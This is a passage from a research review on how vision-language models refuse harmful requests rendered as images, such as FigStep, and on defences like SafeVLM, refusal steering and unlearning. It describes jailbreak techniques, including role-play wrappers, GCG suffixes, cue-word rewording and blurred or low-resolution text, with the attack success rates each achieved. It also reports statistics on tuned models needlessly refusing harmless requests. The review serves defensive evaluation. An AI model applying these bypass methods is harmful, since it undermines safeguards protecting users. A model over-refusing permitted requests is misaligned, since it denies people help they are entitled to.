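The main evidence therefore concerns harmful pictures, not images of text. FigStep appears only in an appendix, where TGA's defence success rate was 17.4%, compared with 0.6% for LLaVA-1.5, so about 83% of the attacks still worked. The figures also look unreliable. The exact value, 17.44%, is not a possible share of 500 questions with one reply each, and the same table's column for role-play attacks is identical to another table's results for a comparison with an image filter. The team's version of textual unlearning defended against only 10.6% of FigStep attacks, whereas Chakraborty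 and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of about 5% for theirs.

TGA would probably need different captions to help with rendered requests. A captioning model may describe FigStep's image as a list on a white background, and training on that caption would pull the hidden states towards those of a harmless description. The exact typed request is the obvious replacement, but averaging over all the tokens could still be a problem. A request for a phishing email and a request for a warning about phishing share most of their vocabulary, so their average hidden states may be too similar to tell apart.

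### Added safety modules

Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, also wanted the language model's existing caution to apply to images, but they added new parts instead of changing how the old ones represent a picture. Their model, SafeVLM, is LLaVA-1.5-7B with three additions:

- a second connector, the safety projector, which extracts risk-related features from the vision encoder's output;
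- two sets of 64 learned safety tokens, one placed beside the ordinary image tokens and one beside the safety projector's;
- a safety head, which combines these features with the typed text and predicts one of six types of risk and one of three levels.

In the first stage of SafeVLM's training, the original model stays frozen while the new modules learn to classify about 11,000 risky and 3,000 clean examples. In the second, the modules stay frozen while the language model learns to use their output from about 100,000 examples, most of them clean. The two stages took about nine hours on A100 GPUs. In use, the safety head's output determines whether the program adds a manually written safety prompt to the user's text.

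The head improves SafeVLM's handling of pornographic images far more than the tokens do. The model scored 1.51 out of 10 with neither, 1.61 with the tokens alone, and 7.64 with the head alone. So SafeVLM works largely as a classifier that rewrites the prompt, and much less by training the language model to recognize harm in images as it does in text.

The main test was RTVLM, a benchmark of 5,200 items from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*. It covers misleading questions, privacy, fairness and safety, mostly with photographs or generated faces. The jailbreak items instead use images of human-written text jailbreaks that contain unsafe questions, and the correct response is always a refusal. GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V) scores the replies out of 10.

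| Model | RTVLM average | RTVLM jailbreak items |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.39 | 7.14 |
| GPT-4V | 7.92 | 9.59 |
| SafeVLM, language model frozen | 8.18 | 9.00 |
| SafeVLM, low-rank update of the language model | 8.26 | 9.50 |

The claim that SafeVLM surpasses GPT-4V is based on an uneven comparison. Liu and colleagues trained SafeVLM on 80% of RTVLM and tested it on the rest, while GPT-4V had no such training. The scores for LLaVA and GPT-4V also match those in the RTVLM paper to two decimals, so the team probably copied them, which means the models may have been tested on different questions.

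The jailbreak result is weaker still. The RTVLM paper describes 400 of these items, but Liu and colleagues list only 22 in their data, so holding back a fifth leaves four or five images for the test. LLaVA's score of 7.14 before any safety training is also suspiciously good for a model that answers most FigStep images. The model may have been unable to read the long jailbreak prompts. Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers emphasised text reading, scored 2.14.

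SafeVLM's errors suggest that its safety head learned a crude association between text in images and jailbreaks. On MME, a general test of visual ability, it classified images of code, arithmetic and text for translation as jailbreak content. SafeVLM scored 0 out of 200 on the translation task, and 50 after the team loosened the filter. The team did not test it on FigStep, where it might do very well by flagging images of text whether or not the request is harmful.

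### Refusal directions from typed text

Steering adds a refusal direction to the hidden states while the model runs, and requires far less training than either of these methods. It can help with images only if the model uses the same direction to refuse requests shown as images.

Refusal directions from typed text seem to carry over to other input formats. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) estimated a separate refusal direction for each input format in three models and found that the directions were highly similar, especially at the final layer. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* uses this similarity in MARS, a training-free method that takes its directions from the language model alone. MARS improved safety on five models while preserving their general ability, although the result depended on the layer and on how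 strongly the directions were applied.

A shared refusal direction doesn't guarantee that applying the same push to every request will work. In Park and colleagues' FigStep test, pushes tailored to each request worked far better than the ordinary refusal direction.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) addresses a related danger, that a push applied to the text can drown out the image. It trains a steering module with four losses, one of which compares the shift $r'_i$ that the module predicts for image $i$ with the shift $r_i$ that separates images the model should refuse from images it should accept:

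$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i r'_i, \sum_i r_i\Big).$$

The target here comes from images, so the method needs examples of images the model should refuse. Directions taken from typed text are appealing because they avoid this need, at least in principle.

### Safety-awareness representation transfer

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) present safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT). The method starts with a direction derived from typed text, then trains that direction while keeping the model's weights frozen.

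They first examined 200 harmful replies from Qwen3-VL-8B to harmless-looking questions with pictures. In 37% of them, the model overlooked the risky element of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the element, for instance by naming a firearm, but missed what it implied. The larger group fits the idea that newer models often represent the harm but connect it only weakly to refusal.

The team also measured attention at the layers where refusal develops. When the models refused typed requests, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text. When the models failed on risky pictures, image tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention to the image. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models give too little attention to visual risks.

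The two percentages have different denominators, though. If the model spread its attention evenly, two harmful tokens in a typed request of 12 would receive 16.7% of it, and 17 harmful tokens in an image of 576 would receive 3.0%. Without the share of tokens that were harmful in each case, the percentages don't establish that the model neglected the harmful image tokens. Adding the steering direction increased attention to those tokens, which is better evidence of neglect.

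#### Choosing and refining the direction

SRT's starting direction is

$$v = \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{cross}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{text}}$ is the average hidden state for explicitly harmful typed requests that the model refuses, and $\mu_{\text{cross}}$ is the average for risky combinations of image and text that it fails to refuse. It points from the failures towards the successes, much like the individual pushes that worked for Park and colleagues, but with one vector for all inputs.

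The team tested one candidate for each layer and token position, measuring its effect on the refusal score $R$, the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal word. They kept the candidate whose increase in $R$ on risky inputs most exceeded its effect on harmless ones. The best candidates came from just before the layers where refusal develops, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Training then adjusts this vector, $v_0$, into a refined one, $v$. Two preservation losses keep its effect on the risky inputs $D_{\text{cross}}$:

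$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{cross}}}\big[E(x;v_0) - E(x;v)\big]_+ \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{cross}}}\big[R(x;v_0) - R(x;v)\big]_+.$$

Here $E(x;v)$ is the relative change that the vector causes in a later hidden state, and $[a]_+$ is $a$ if positive and zero otherwise. The losses penalise the refined vector only if it does less than the original. If $v_0$ raises the chance of a refusal to 80% and $v$ to 70%, the log-odds drop from 1.39 to 0.85 and the loss is 0.54. At 85% it would be zero. Two suppression losses push the other way on the harmless inputs $D_{\text{benign}}$:

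$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{benign}}}\big[E(x;v)\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{benign}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x;v)\big)\big].$$

They shrink the vector's effect on the hidden states and the predicted words, and serve the same purpose as the preservation term in the schematic loss.

The training data was 300 risky samples from VLSBench, whose typed questions look harmless, and 217 harmless samples from MM-Vet. Training took about 30 minutes on four A100 processors.

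#### Results on FigStep

None of the training samples was a FigStep image, but FigStep's ASR fell on all six models:

| Model | No defence | Best of four other defences | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.8% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.0% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.8% | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2% | Not reported | 1.8% |
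| Gemma-3-27B | 22.8% | Not reported | 0.4% |

The judge counted only fully compliant replies as successes, so all of these figures are lower than they would be if partly compliant replies also counted. The advantage over the other defences is large for two models, but only eight questions out of 500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and five for InternVL2.

Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's improvement came from the unrefined direction, which cut the ASR to 12.6%. On Gemma-3-12B, the unrefined direction stopped every attack but lowered the MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0. Refinement raised the ASR by one point and restored the MM-Vet score to 62.3. That score overstates how well the method preserves performance, because the same MM-Vet questions served as its harmless training data. MME is a fairer check because it was not used in training, and Gemma's MME score fell from 2,111 to 2,084.

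The choice of risky examples seems to matter little. When Xiao and colleagues replaced VLSBench with SIUO, a dataset in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone, the attack success rate on FigStep for Qwen3-VL-8B was 9.2%. With a quarter of the original training data, it was 8.8%.

SRT did worse on harmful pictures with safe typed text. On HoliSafe's examples of these, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave unsafe replies 64.5% of the time, and LLaVA-OneVision 90.7%. A direction that comes from text may work better on images of text because the models can read the harmful words. The HoliSafe test is also stricter, because it counts every reply without a refusal phrase as unsafe.

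SRT can only transfer refusals that a model already has, and Xiao and colleagues note that it assumes the model reliably refuses explicit typed requests. They did not test FigStep's questions as typed text, so it isn't known how much of the remaining ASR comes from questions the models would refuse if typed, and how much is advice they would give either way.

### What each method changes and needs

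| Method | What training updates | Data it needs | Evidence on images of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schematic paired loss | The language model, fully or by low-rank update | Each request typed and rendered, with harmless twins | None |
| Self-distillation (Sun and colleagues) | The language model | Typed questions and images of them | Reading accuracy only |
| Text-Guided Alignment | The connector, then the whole model | Images with captions and retrieved texts | FigStep in an appendix, with doubtful figures |
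| SafeVLM | New modules, then the language model | Images with labels for type and level of risk | A few jailbreak images, no FigStep |
| SRT | One vector | Separate sets of refused typed requests, risky image-text inputs and harmless inputs | FigStep on six models |

Only the schematic loss and self-distillation match an image with the exact words it contains. TGA matches an image with a description, and SRT compares averages over unrelated sets. A model trained with either TGA or SRT can therefore learn that an image is about a dangerous subject without learning what the request is. That may be enough for FigStep, where every request is harmful, but it helps less with a harmless request on the same subject.

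SRT has the best evidence of the three safety methods, and it needs few resources, so it would be easy to repeat with rendered requests in place of VLSBench's pictures. But training on plain refusal examples has worked better on FigStep. Post-hoc training on VLGuard brought the ASR to 0.0% on LLaVA-1.5 in Zong and colleagues' tests, and on two newer models in Ding and colleagues' tests. SRT left it at 8.2% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% on InternVL2. To justify its extra complexity, a method that ties images to typed text would have to do better elsewhere, either by answering harmless rendered requests that a VLGuard-trained model refuses or by treating each request the same way whether it is typed or rendered. None of the three safety studies tested for either advantage.

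## Shortcuts and needless refusals after safety fine-tuning

VLGuard training reduced FigStep's attack success rate to zero on several models. Because every request in FigStep is harmful, a model could also reach that score by refusing anything with a certain look or wording. Detecting this requires testing the model on harmless requests.

### How a shortcut forms

Fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting which examples call for a refusal, however it does so. Here is an invented training set of 1,000 images:

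| Image | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly text | 380 | 20 |
| Photograph | 120 | 480 |

If the model initially gives a refusal a probability of 50%, its average loss on the images of text is 0.69. Raising that probability to 95% for every image of text cuts the loss to 0.20, and the model can do this without reading the words. Reading them would remove the rest of the loss, but only 20 examples train the model to read them.

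The rule fails in use because a smaller share of the images of text are harmful than in training. If users upload 1,000 images of text and 10 of them are harmful, the model refuses about 950, of which about 940 are harmless. A test made up only of harmful images would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and would not count the refusals of harmless images.

### Wording cues after VLGuard training

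The cue can also be in the typed instruction. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that one wording occurred in over 80% of VLGuard's harmless instructions, while another occurred only in harmful ones. Rewording a request to include one of these cues, without changing its meaning, can make a tuned model answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test set. The last two rows are unlearning methods. TextVQA tests how well a model reads text in photographs.

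| Training | Harmful requests answered | Same, reworded | Harmless requests refused | Same, reworded | TextVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 58.2% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 57.8% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 57.8% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 56.9% |

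The figures for reworded harmful requests are inflated because the test used three rewordings of each request and counted a success if the model answered at least one. With one rewording, the two VLGuard models answered about 25% of the requests. But the extra tries can't explain the whole effect, since paraphrases without the cue remained ineffective.

The tuned models learned more than the shortcut. They answered fewer reworded harmful requests than the untuned model, which answered 74% after a single rewording. If wording alone decided the outcome, the rates should have been about the same. The results on harmless requests are more worrying, because a single rewording made the tuned models refuse nine out of ten. On those requests, the wording overrode almost everything else.

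Chen and colleagues also tested FigStep. After three rewordings, the ASR rose from zero to 20% for the mixed model, 28% for the post-hoc one, and 36–40% for the low-rank versions. The percentages are all even, which suggests a sample of 50 questions. The method changes only the typed text, so the harmful words in the image presumably stayed the same. The original zeros therefore depended partly on the typed instruction. The tuned models still resisted most of the attacks, while the untuned model's ASR was 86%.

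Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the VLGuard pictures made almost no difference to either kind of error. This is consistent with the models relying on a cue in the typed text, but it doesn't rule out a separate visual cue.

Even without rewording, the VLGuard models refused 60–69% of the questions the team selected from SPA-VL as harmless, compared with 15% before training. They refused under 5% of VLGuard's own harmless questions. SPA-VL covers sensitive subjects, so some of the refusals on its questions may be reasonable, but a test set from the same source as the training data understates the problem of needless refusals.

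### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues propose training without refusals as targets, so that no wording can become associated with them. They adapted two unlearning methods from language models. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimises

$$\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2,$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's hidden state for an unsafe example $x$ at certain layers, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ a constant. Harmful material then produces hidden states that carry no useful meaning.

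Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead makes the unsafe data less probable than it is under a frozen copy of the model. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right).$$

With the team's setting of $\beta = 0.6$, the loss is 2.31 when the two models assign the same probability, 0.20 when the trained model's probability is a hundredth of the copy's, and 0.01 when it is a ten-thousandth. Lowering the probability further therefore barely reduces the loss. The unlearning loss of Chakraborty and colleagues has no such lower bound. Both methods need ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples, because without it the models often became unstable or collapsed.

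Both methods made the model far less sensitive to rewording and lowered most general test scores by about a point. But on harmful VLGuard requests in their original wording, the RMU model refused only 5% of the time and gave irrelevant replies 94% of the time. The NPO model's replies were split about evenly between refusals and irrelevant replies. Someone who asks in good faith probably learns more from a refusal than from an irrelevant reply.

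This also makes RMU's low rate of needless refusals harder to interpret, since an irrelevant reply to a harmless question doesn't count as a refusal. The model's general test scores suggest that such replies were not widespread. The judge's instructions classed vague or poorly written replies as irrelevant, so a garbled harmful answer from an unlearned model could have counted as safe. The team tested only the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5.

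### Refusing a blank image

Ding and colleagues found a visual cue in newer models. They used MSSBench, in which the same typed instruction is safe with one picture and unsafe with another. After post-hoc VLGuard training, they gave two models the safe instructions with the matching picture, with a plain white image, and with no image:

| Model after VLGuard | Refusals, matching picture | Refusals, white image | Refusals, no image |
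|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.5% | 48.7% | 38.0% |

Adding a white image raised Qwen2-VL's refusal rate on harmless instructions by 25 points and InternVL's by 11, even though the image adds no information. FigStep's images are also mostly white, so the same effect may partly explain the zeros there. It can't fully explain them, because both models refused every FigStep request but still answered many harmless instructions paired with a white image. The text in FigStep's images must also have mattered, either because of its content or simply because it was there.

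The team traced the problem to VLGuard's target replies, most of which are short apologies. They had a larger model rewrite the replies to explain what was unsafe and then give a safe response. Qwen2-VL's score on a general multi-image test fell from 62.9% to 45.8% after training on the original VLGuard, but was 61.8% with the rewritten replies. FigStep's attack success rate stayed below 1% on both models.

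Training on better replies did not necessarily improve a model's judgement, however. With the original VLGuard replies, InternVL was cautious in 60.3% of MSSBench's unsafe situations and about 36.7% of its safe ones, a difference of 23.7 points. With the rewritten replies, the figures were 35.4% and 11.7%, a difference of 23.8 points. The model had become less cautious in both kinds of situation and was no better at telling them apart. For Qwen2-VL, the difference shrank from 26 points to 14. FigStep results barely reflected these changes, so models with a near-zero ASR on FigStep can differ widely in how often they refuse needlessly.

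### Adding ordinary examples

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to mix in helpfulness data. Zong and colleagues tested how much this helps by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard with and without 5,000 ordinary examples from either LLaVA's own training data or Alpaca, a text-only dataset.

| Training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful XSTest questions answered | Average on image tests |
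|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.2% | 26.5% | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6% | 0.0% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8% | 6.0% | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 Alpaca examples | 81.1% | 8.5% | 61.5 |

Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone cut the number of harmless questions the model answered from 228 to 104 out of 250, and adding LLaVA's ordinary training examples raised it to 202. The remaining loss may be a reasonable trade, since the tuned model still did better on both harmless and harmful questions than Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from.

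XSTest's questions are all text-only, so the recovery is weak evidence about how models handle images of text. The mix of training examples gives some reason to doubt that it carries over. All of VLGuard's examples include an image, and roughly two-thirds are refusals. Adding 5,000 LLaVA examples, most of which also have images, lowers the share of refusals among image examples to about a quarter. Adding Alpaca examples instead leaves that share at two-thirds, because they are all text. A model trained on the Alpaca mix could learn to answer typed questions normally but needlessly refuse questions that come with images, and XSTest would not detect this.

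The average score on standard image tests may not reveal needless refusals either, because these tests rarely include harmless requests that look dangerous. After training on VLGuard alone, the average rose slightly even though the model was refusing more than half of XSTest's harmless questions.

*Compositional Unalignment* points out that the phrases VLGuard uses to detect refusals include "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers. Rates of needless refusal measured with this list are therefore upper bounds, but such miscounting could hardly explain a fall from 91.2% to 41.6% on the same questions.

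Newer models have the same problem on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests with images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a result by Rong and colleagues (2026) in which VLGuard training raised refusals on MOSSBench from 21.0% to 95.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The paper's own training, which included the model's own correct answers to harmless requests, raised them from 15.3% to between 24.7% and 27.0% for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B. The tuned model refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests that were closer to its training data. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole contrast to the harmless data, but 95% is a remarkable failure for a dataset that seemed to do almost no harm to LLaVA.

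### Harmless images of text

To find out whether VLGuard's effect on FigStep comes from a shortcut, a tester would give the tuned model harmless images of text. These would fill the fourth cell of the balanced design, and different kinds would expose different cues:

| Harmless request | Feature it shares with harmful rendered requests | What a refusal would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a scanned letter | An image consisting mostly of text | The model reacts to the appearance of the image |
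| Explain a safety notice about a toxic cleaner | Dangerous vocabulary | It reacts to keywords |
| Help with a homework sheet that has numbered blanks | A list to complete | It reacts to FigStep's format |
| Give the date of a news report about a bombing, from a screenshot | Harmful events described in the image | It judges the image and ignores what the user asked |

A model that refuses all four has learned very little about harm. A model that refuses only the safety notice can read the words but doesn't interpret them well enough, so it needs different training data.

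*DUAL-Bench* comes closest to such a test. It renders 1,200 harmful instructions and 1,200 harmless counterparts as images and asks the model to describe each one. Of 18 released models, 17 refused fewer than 2% of the harmless images. Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7%, mainly because it tried to carry out the instructions instead of describing the images. Refusal rates on the harmful images ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1.

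So these models do not refuse an image just because it shows text. But the harmless images were easy, because the researchers had replaced dangerous things with innocent ones, such as a bomb with a cake. The benchmark would therefore detect a model that refused the scanned letter, but probably not one that refused the safety notice. It also does not compare models before and after safety fine-tuning.

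Li and colleagues' test of unrelated harmless questions alongside images of harmful text is more like the news screenshot. Refusal rates differed widely between models that were about equally good at refusing harmful text when the typed question referred to it:

| Model | Refusals when the question refers to the harmful text | Refusals when the question is unrelated and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 10.6% |
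| Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.6% | 54.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B refuses nearly all rendered harmful requests and still answers most unrelated questions about the same images. Its refusals depend on what the user wants, so a shortcut based on the image alone cannot explain them. The study rendered only harmful text, so its results don't show how these models treat a harmless page.

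Models seem to read text almost as well after safety fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, VLGuard training lowered LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA accuracy by about half a point with full fine-tuning and a point with low-rank fine-tuning. Unlearning lowered it by up to 1.6 points. But TextVQA asks short factual questions about photographs of things like signs and labels. These questions probably tend to use the wording that VLGuard associates with answers, so they would be unlikely to trigger the shortcut. Good TextVQA scores therefore don't show that the tuned models would still summarise a letter or fill in a form.

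A safety method that reacts to how a page looks can do severe damage, as when SafeVLM scored zero on translation. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for VLGuard, which would compare a model's responses to harmless FigStep-style images before and after training.

### How much extra caution is acceptable

A developer might accept some needless refusals because a user who gets one can usually type the request instead, whereas a harmful answer can't be taken back. *DUAL-Bench* notes that even describing an image can spread harmful text, which is some reason to be strict. But the user may have a good reason to ask, such as wanting to help a friend whose message mentions self-harm. The benchmark therefore favours a reply that completes the harmless part of the task and warns about the rest. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this for only 12.9% of the harmful images.

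The number of needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If 1,000 of every million rendered requests are harmful, and safety fine-tuning cuts the ASR from 60% to 5% but raises needless refusals from 1% to 11%, it would prevent 550 harmful answers and cause 99,900 extra refusals, or about 182 for each harmful answer prevented. Many people would accept that ratio to prevent help with a weapon, but hardly anyone would accept it to prevent tenancy advice, which FigStep also counts as a failure.

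To balance harmful answers against needless refusals, a developer could train several versions of a model with different amounts of harmless rendered text. The developer could then test each version on matched harmful and harmless requests, both typed and rendered, and measure the two error rates for each topic. Among versions that answer harmful requests equally often, the best is the one that refuses the fewest harmless images. If it still refuses more of them than of the same requests typed, the difference is the extra caution caused by the image. The developer could also weight the errors by how often each topic occurs in real use, which outside researchers usually can't observe.

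## Whether trained refusal holds for new fonts, layouts and scripts

A safety training set can include only some renderings of text, but the model should also refuse harmful requests in others, such as a photograph of a handwritten note or a poster in Hindi. Researchers can test this directly by training a model on some fonts, layouts or scripts and testing it on others absent from the safety data. Most have instead varied the rendering on finished models. This shows which images a model refuses, but it is weak evidence of how training generalises, because outsiders rarely know what the developer trained on. If a commercial model refuses FigStep in every layout, it may have generalised from a few examples, or its developer may have trained it on all of those layouts.

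### Training on some renderings and testing on others

No published study seems to have trained a model to refuse requests rendered in some fonts, layouts or scripts and then tested it on others. Zong and colleagues held out a topic instead, and *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* tests its tuned models on a held-out domain of 164 items. The closest evidence is that refusal training on VLGuard transfers to FigStep, but nobody divided VLGuard's images by font or layout, so the result doesn't show which kinds of new rendering the refusal would cover.

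Adversarial training, which exposes a model during training to inputs designed to defeat it, provides some indirect evidence. *E²AT* (2025) trains LLaVA against combined text and image attacks, where the image attacks make small changes to pixels. One version had an attack success rate of 18% on FigStep. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) also tests an adversarially trained model on a small set of FigStep questions. If the training images contained no rendered requests, going from pixel noise to FigStep is a bigger change than going from one font to another. But a single FigStep score doesn't show how refusal varies with font, layout or script.

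The rest of the evidence comes from finished models.

### Font size and distortion

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) ran the largest test of size and distortion, reported in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They gave four models 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, both as typed text and as images of black text on a white background in twelve sizes. They also rotated or blurred images at one ordinary size, or changed their colours, contrast or noise. They count the unaltered image as one of their ten transformations. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted any information that could help with the harmful aim, even if it came with warnings.

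| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Rendered, ordinary size | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Rendered, smallest size | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Rendered, turned sideways | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Rendered, heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

At ordinary size, rendered requests succeeded less often than typed ones on all four models, although the difference for Qwen3-VL was under a point. The refusal gap was −28 points for GPT-4o and −30 for Claude, the reverse of the original FigStep result. Size hardly mattered across the ten larger settings, where GPT-4o stayed between 5.7% and 7.7% and Mistral between 72.6% and 75.5%. Both experiments included the ordinary size, and Qwen3-VL scored 48.2% in one and 43.4% in the other, so differences of a few points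 between sizes mean little.

The typed figures are high because the prompts were already jailbreaks, requests written to get past a model's refusals. About 23% came from GCG, an automated method that appends a string of odd characters to a request. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% when rendered as images, and they account for about 58% of the overall fall in the success rate on that model. GCG picks its string token by token, and an image doesn't contain those tokens, so rendering may have broken the attack. But the success rate of ordinary-language jailbreaks also fell, from 10.1% to 2.2% on GPT-4o and from 42.8% to 21.0% on Claude.

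Attaching an image may account for some of the rest. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that adding a blank image to typed harmful requests cut the ASR from 18% to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a slightly newer model, but raised it from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B, an open model. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test typed requests with a blank image, so their comparison combines the effect of rendering the words as an image with the effect of attaching any image.

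A slight tilt lowered Claude's attack success rate from 18.0% to 8.3%. The team describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, which is true of the drop in percentage points, but its relative fall was larger than Mistral's. GPT-4o was the only model whose rate did not change with a tilt.

None of this tests new typefaces, because the team used one standard sans-serif font throughout.

### Refusing or failing to read

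A low ASR on distorted text may only mean that the model couldn't read it. If $r$ is the share of requests that the model reads and $a$ the share of those that it answers, then

$$\text{ASR} = r \times a,$$

assuming that it never gives a harmful answer to a request it can't read. A model that reads 30% of the images and answers 40% of those requests has an ASR of 12%. So does a model that reads everything and answers 12%. The first model will become less safe as its reading improves.

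*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, a companion paper by two of the same researchers, separates failures to read from refusals for 50 requests. At the smallest text size, GPT-4o reported that it couldn't read 35 of them and refused 10. The researchers then altered the pixels slightly to bring each image closer to its text in the embedding space of several other models. GPT-4o now failed to read 10 images, refused 28 and answered one. Its low attack success rate on tiny text had come mostly from failing to read, but when it could read more of the requests it refused most of them, so its refusal did hold for this unusual rendering.

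Claude was less consistent. On heavily blurred text, it gave 39 empty replies. The same kind of alteration reduced these to 14 and produced 14 harmful answers. On sideways text, its refusals fell from 27 to 19, and it gave 11 harmful answers.

These counts don't estimate how often either model would fail on ordinary requests. The researchers chose requests that both GPT-4o and Claude had answered when typed but not in the distorted image, and favoured those that the models tended to answer at ordinary size. The starting ASR was therefore zero by construction. Running the unaltered images again would probably have produced a few answers, but the number is unknown without a repeat run.

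A model that reads rendered text poorly doesn't necessarily have a low attack success rate either. *Text2VLM* found that the open models it tested handled rendered text worse than typed text on ordinary tasks, yet rendering also weakened their refusals. The models evidently read the images well enough to answer many harmful requests.

### Degraded text that models answer more often

Song and colleagues got a very different result for text that was degraded but still readable. They collected 770 harmful requests from three benchmarks, wrapped each in a role-play scenario, and rendered it as an image at nine resolutions, from illegible to sharp. Three language models judged the replies, and a person settled the 4.1% of cases where the judges disagreed. The team also asked each tested model to transcribe the images, to measure reading separately from refusal.

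This table covers seven of the ten models. The degraded column shows the resolution with the highest ASR for each model, and the last column shows how accurately the model transcribed text at that resolution.

| Model | Typed ASR | Sharp image ASR | Degraded image ASR | Characters transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 2.1% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
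| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 17.3% | 4.7% | 47.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% | 92.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 48.1% | 57.5% | 99.5% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

Claude gave no harmful answers to typed requests or sharp images, but it answered 330 of the 770 requests when the text was degraded, while still transcribing 92% of the characters. At the lowest resolution, no model could read the text, and the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero for all of them. For GPT-4.1, Claude and Doubao, the ASR rose as the text became readable and fell again as it became sharp.

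Picking the worst of nine resolutions slightly exaggerates the increase. That could matter for Intern-S1, which answered almost everything anyway, but not for the models with large increases. GLM-4.5V fits the pattern less well, because even the sharpest images weakened its refusal. Its ASR on them was 58.3%, twice the rate for typed requests.

Song and colleagues also tried six other kinds of damage on Doubao and Qwen3-VL. Blur had by far the largest effect, raising the ASR to 46.9% on Doubao and 64.9% on Qwen3-VL. Noise, distortion, occlusion and similar changes produced ASRs of 9.5–13.8% on Doubao, compared with 3.5% for undamaged images, and 11.8–17.8% on Qwen3-VL, compared with 8.1%. It is unclear whether these tests used the role-play wrapper. The 8.1% baseline matches neither of Qwen3-VL's other results for sharp images, which were 35.1% with the wrapper and 3.1% without it.

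One small result covers lettering itself. Attacks on Doubao succeeded 3.8% of the time on sharp images with adversarial typography, about as often as on ordinary sharp images.

### What could explain the conflict

The two studies agree better on sharp text than their headline results suggest. In both, an OpenAI model answered rendered requests much less often than typed ones. They conflict mainly on what happens when readable text becomes harder to read. In one study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate falls from about 18% to 15% under moderate blur and to 0.7% under heavy blur, while in the other it rises from zero to 43% as resolution drops.

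Letter size doesn't resolve this, because the letters in Song's most successful images were about as tall, in pixels, as those in Balakrishnan's smallest sizes. In Balakrishnan's tests, Claude's ASR was 21.6% at the third-smallest size and 16–19% at larger sizes, which is at most a faint version of the peak that Song and colleagues found. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't measure transcription accuracy, so their small text may have been harder for the models to read than Song's text of similar size.

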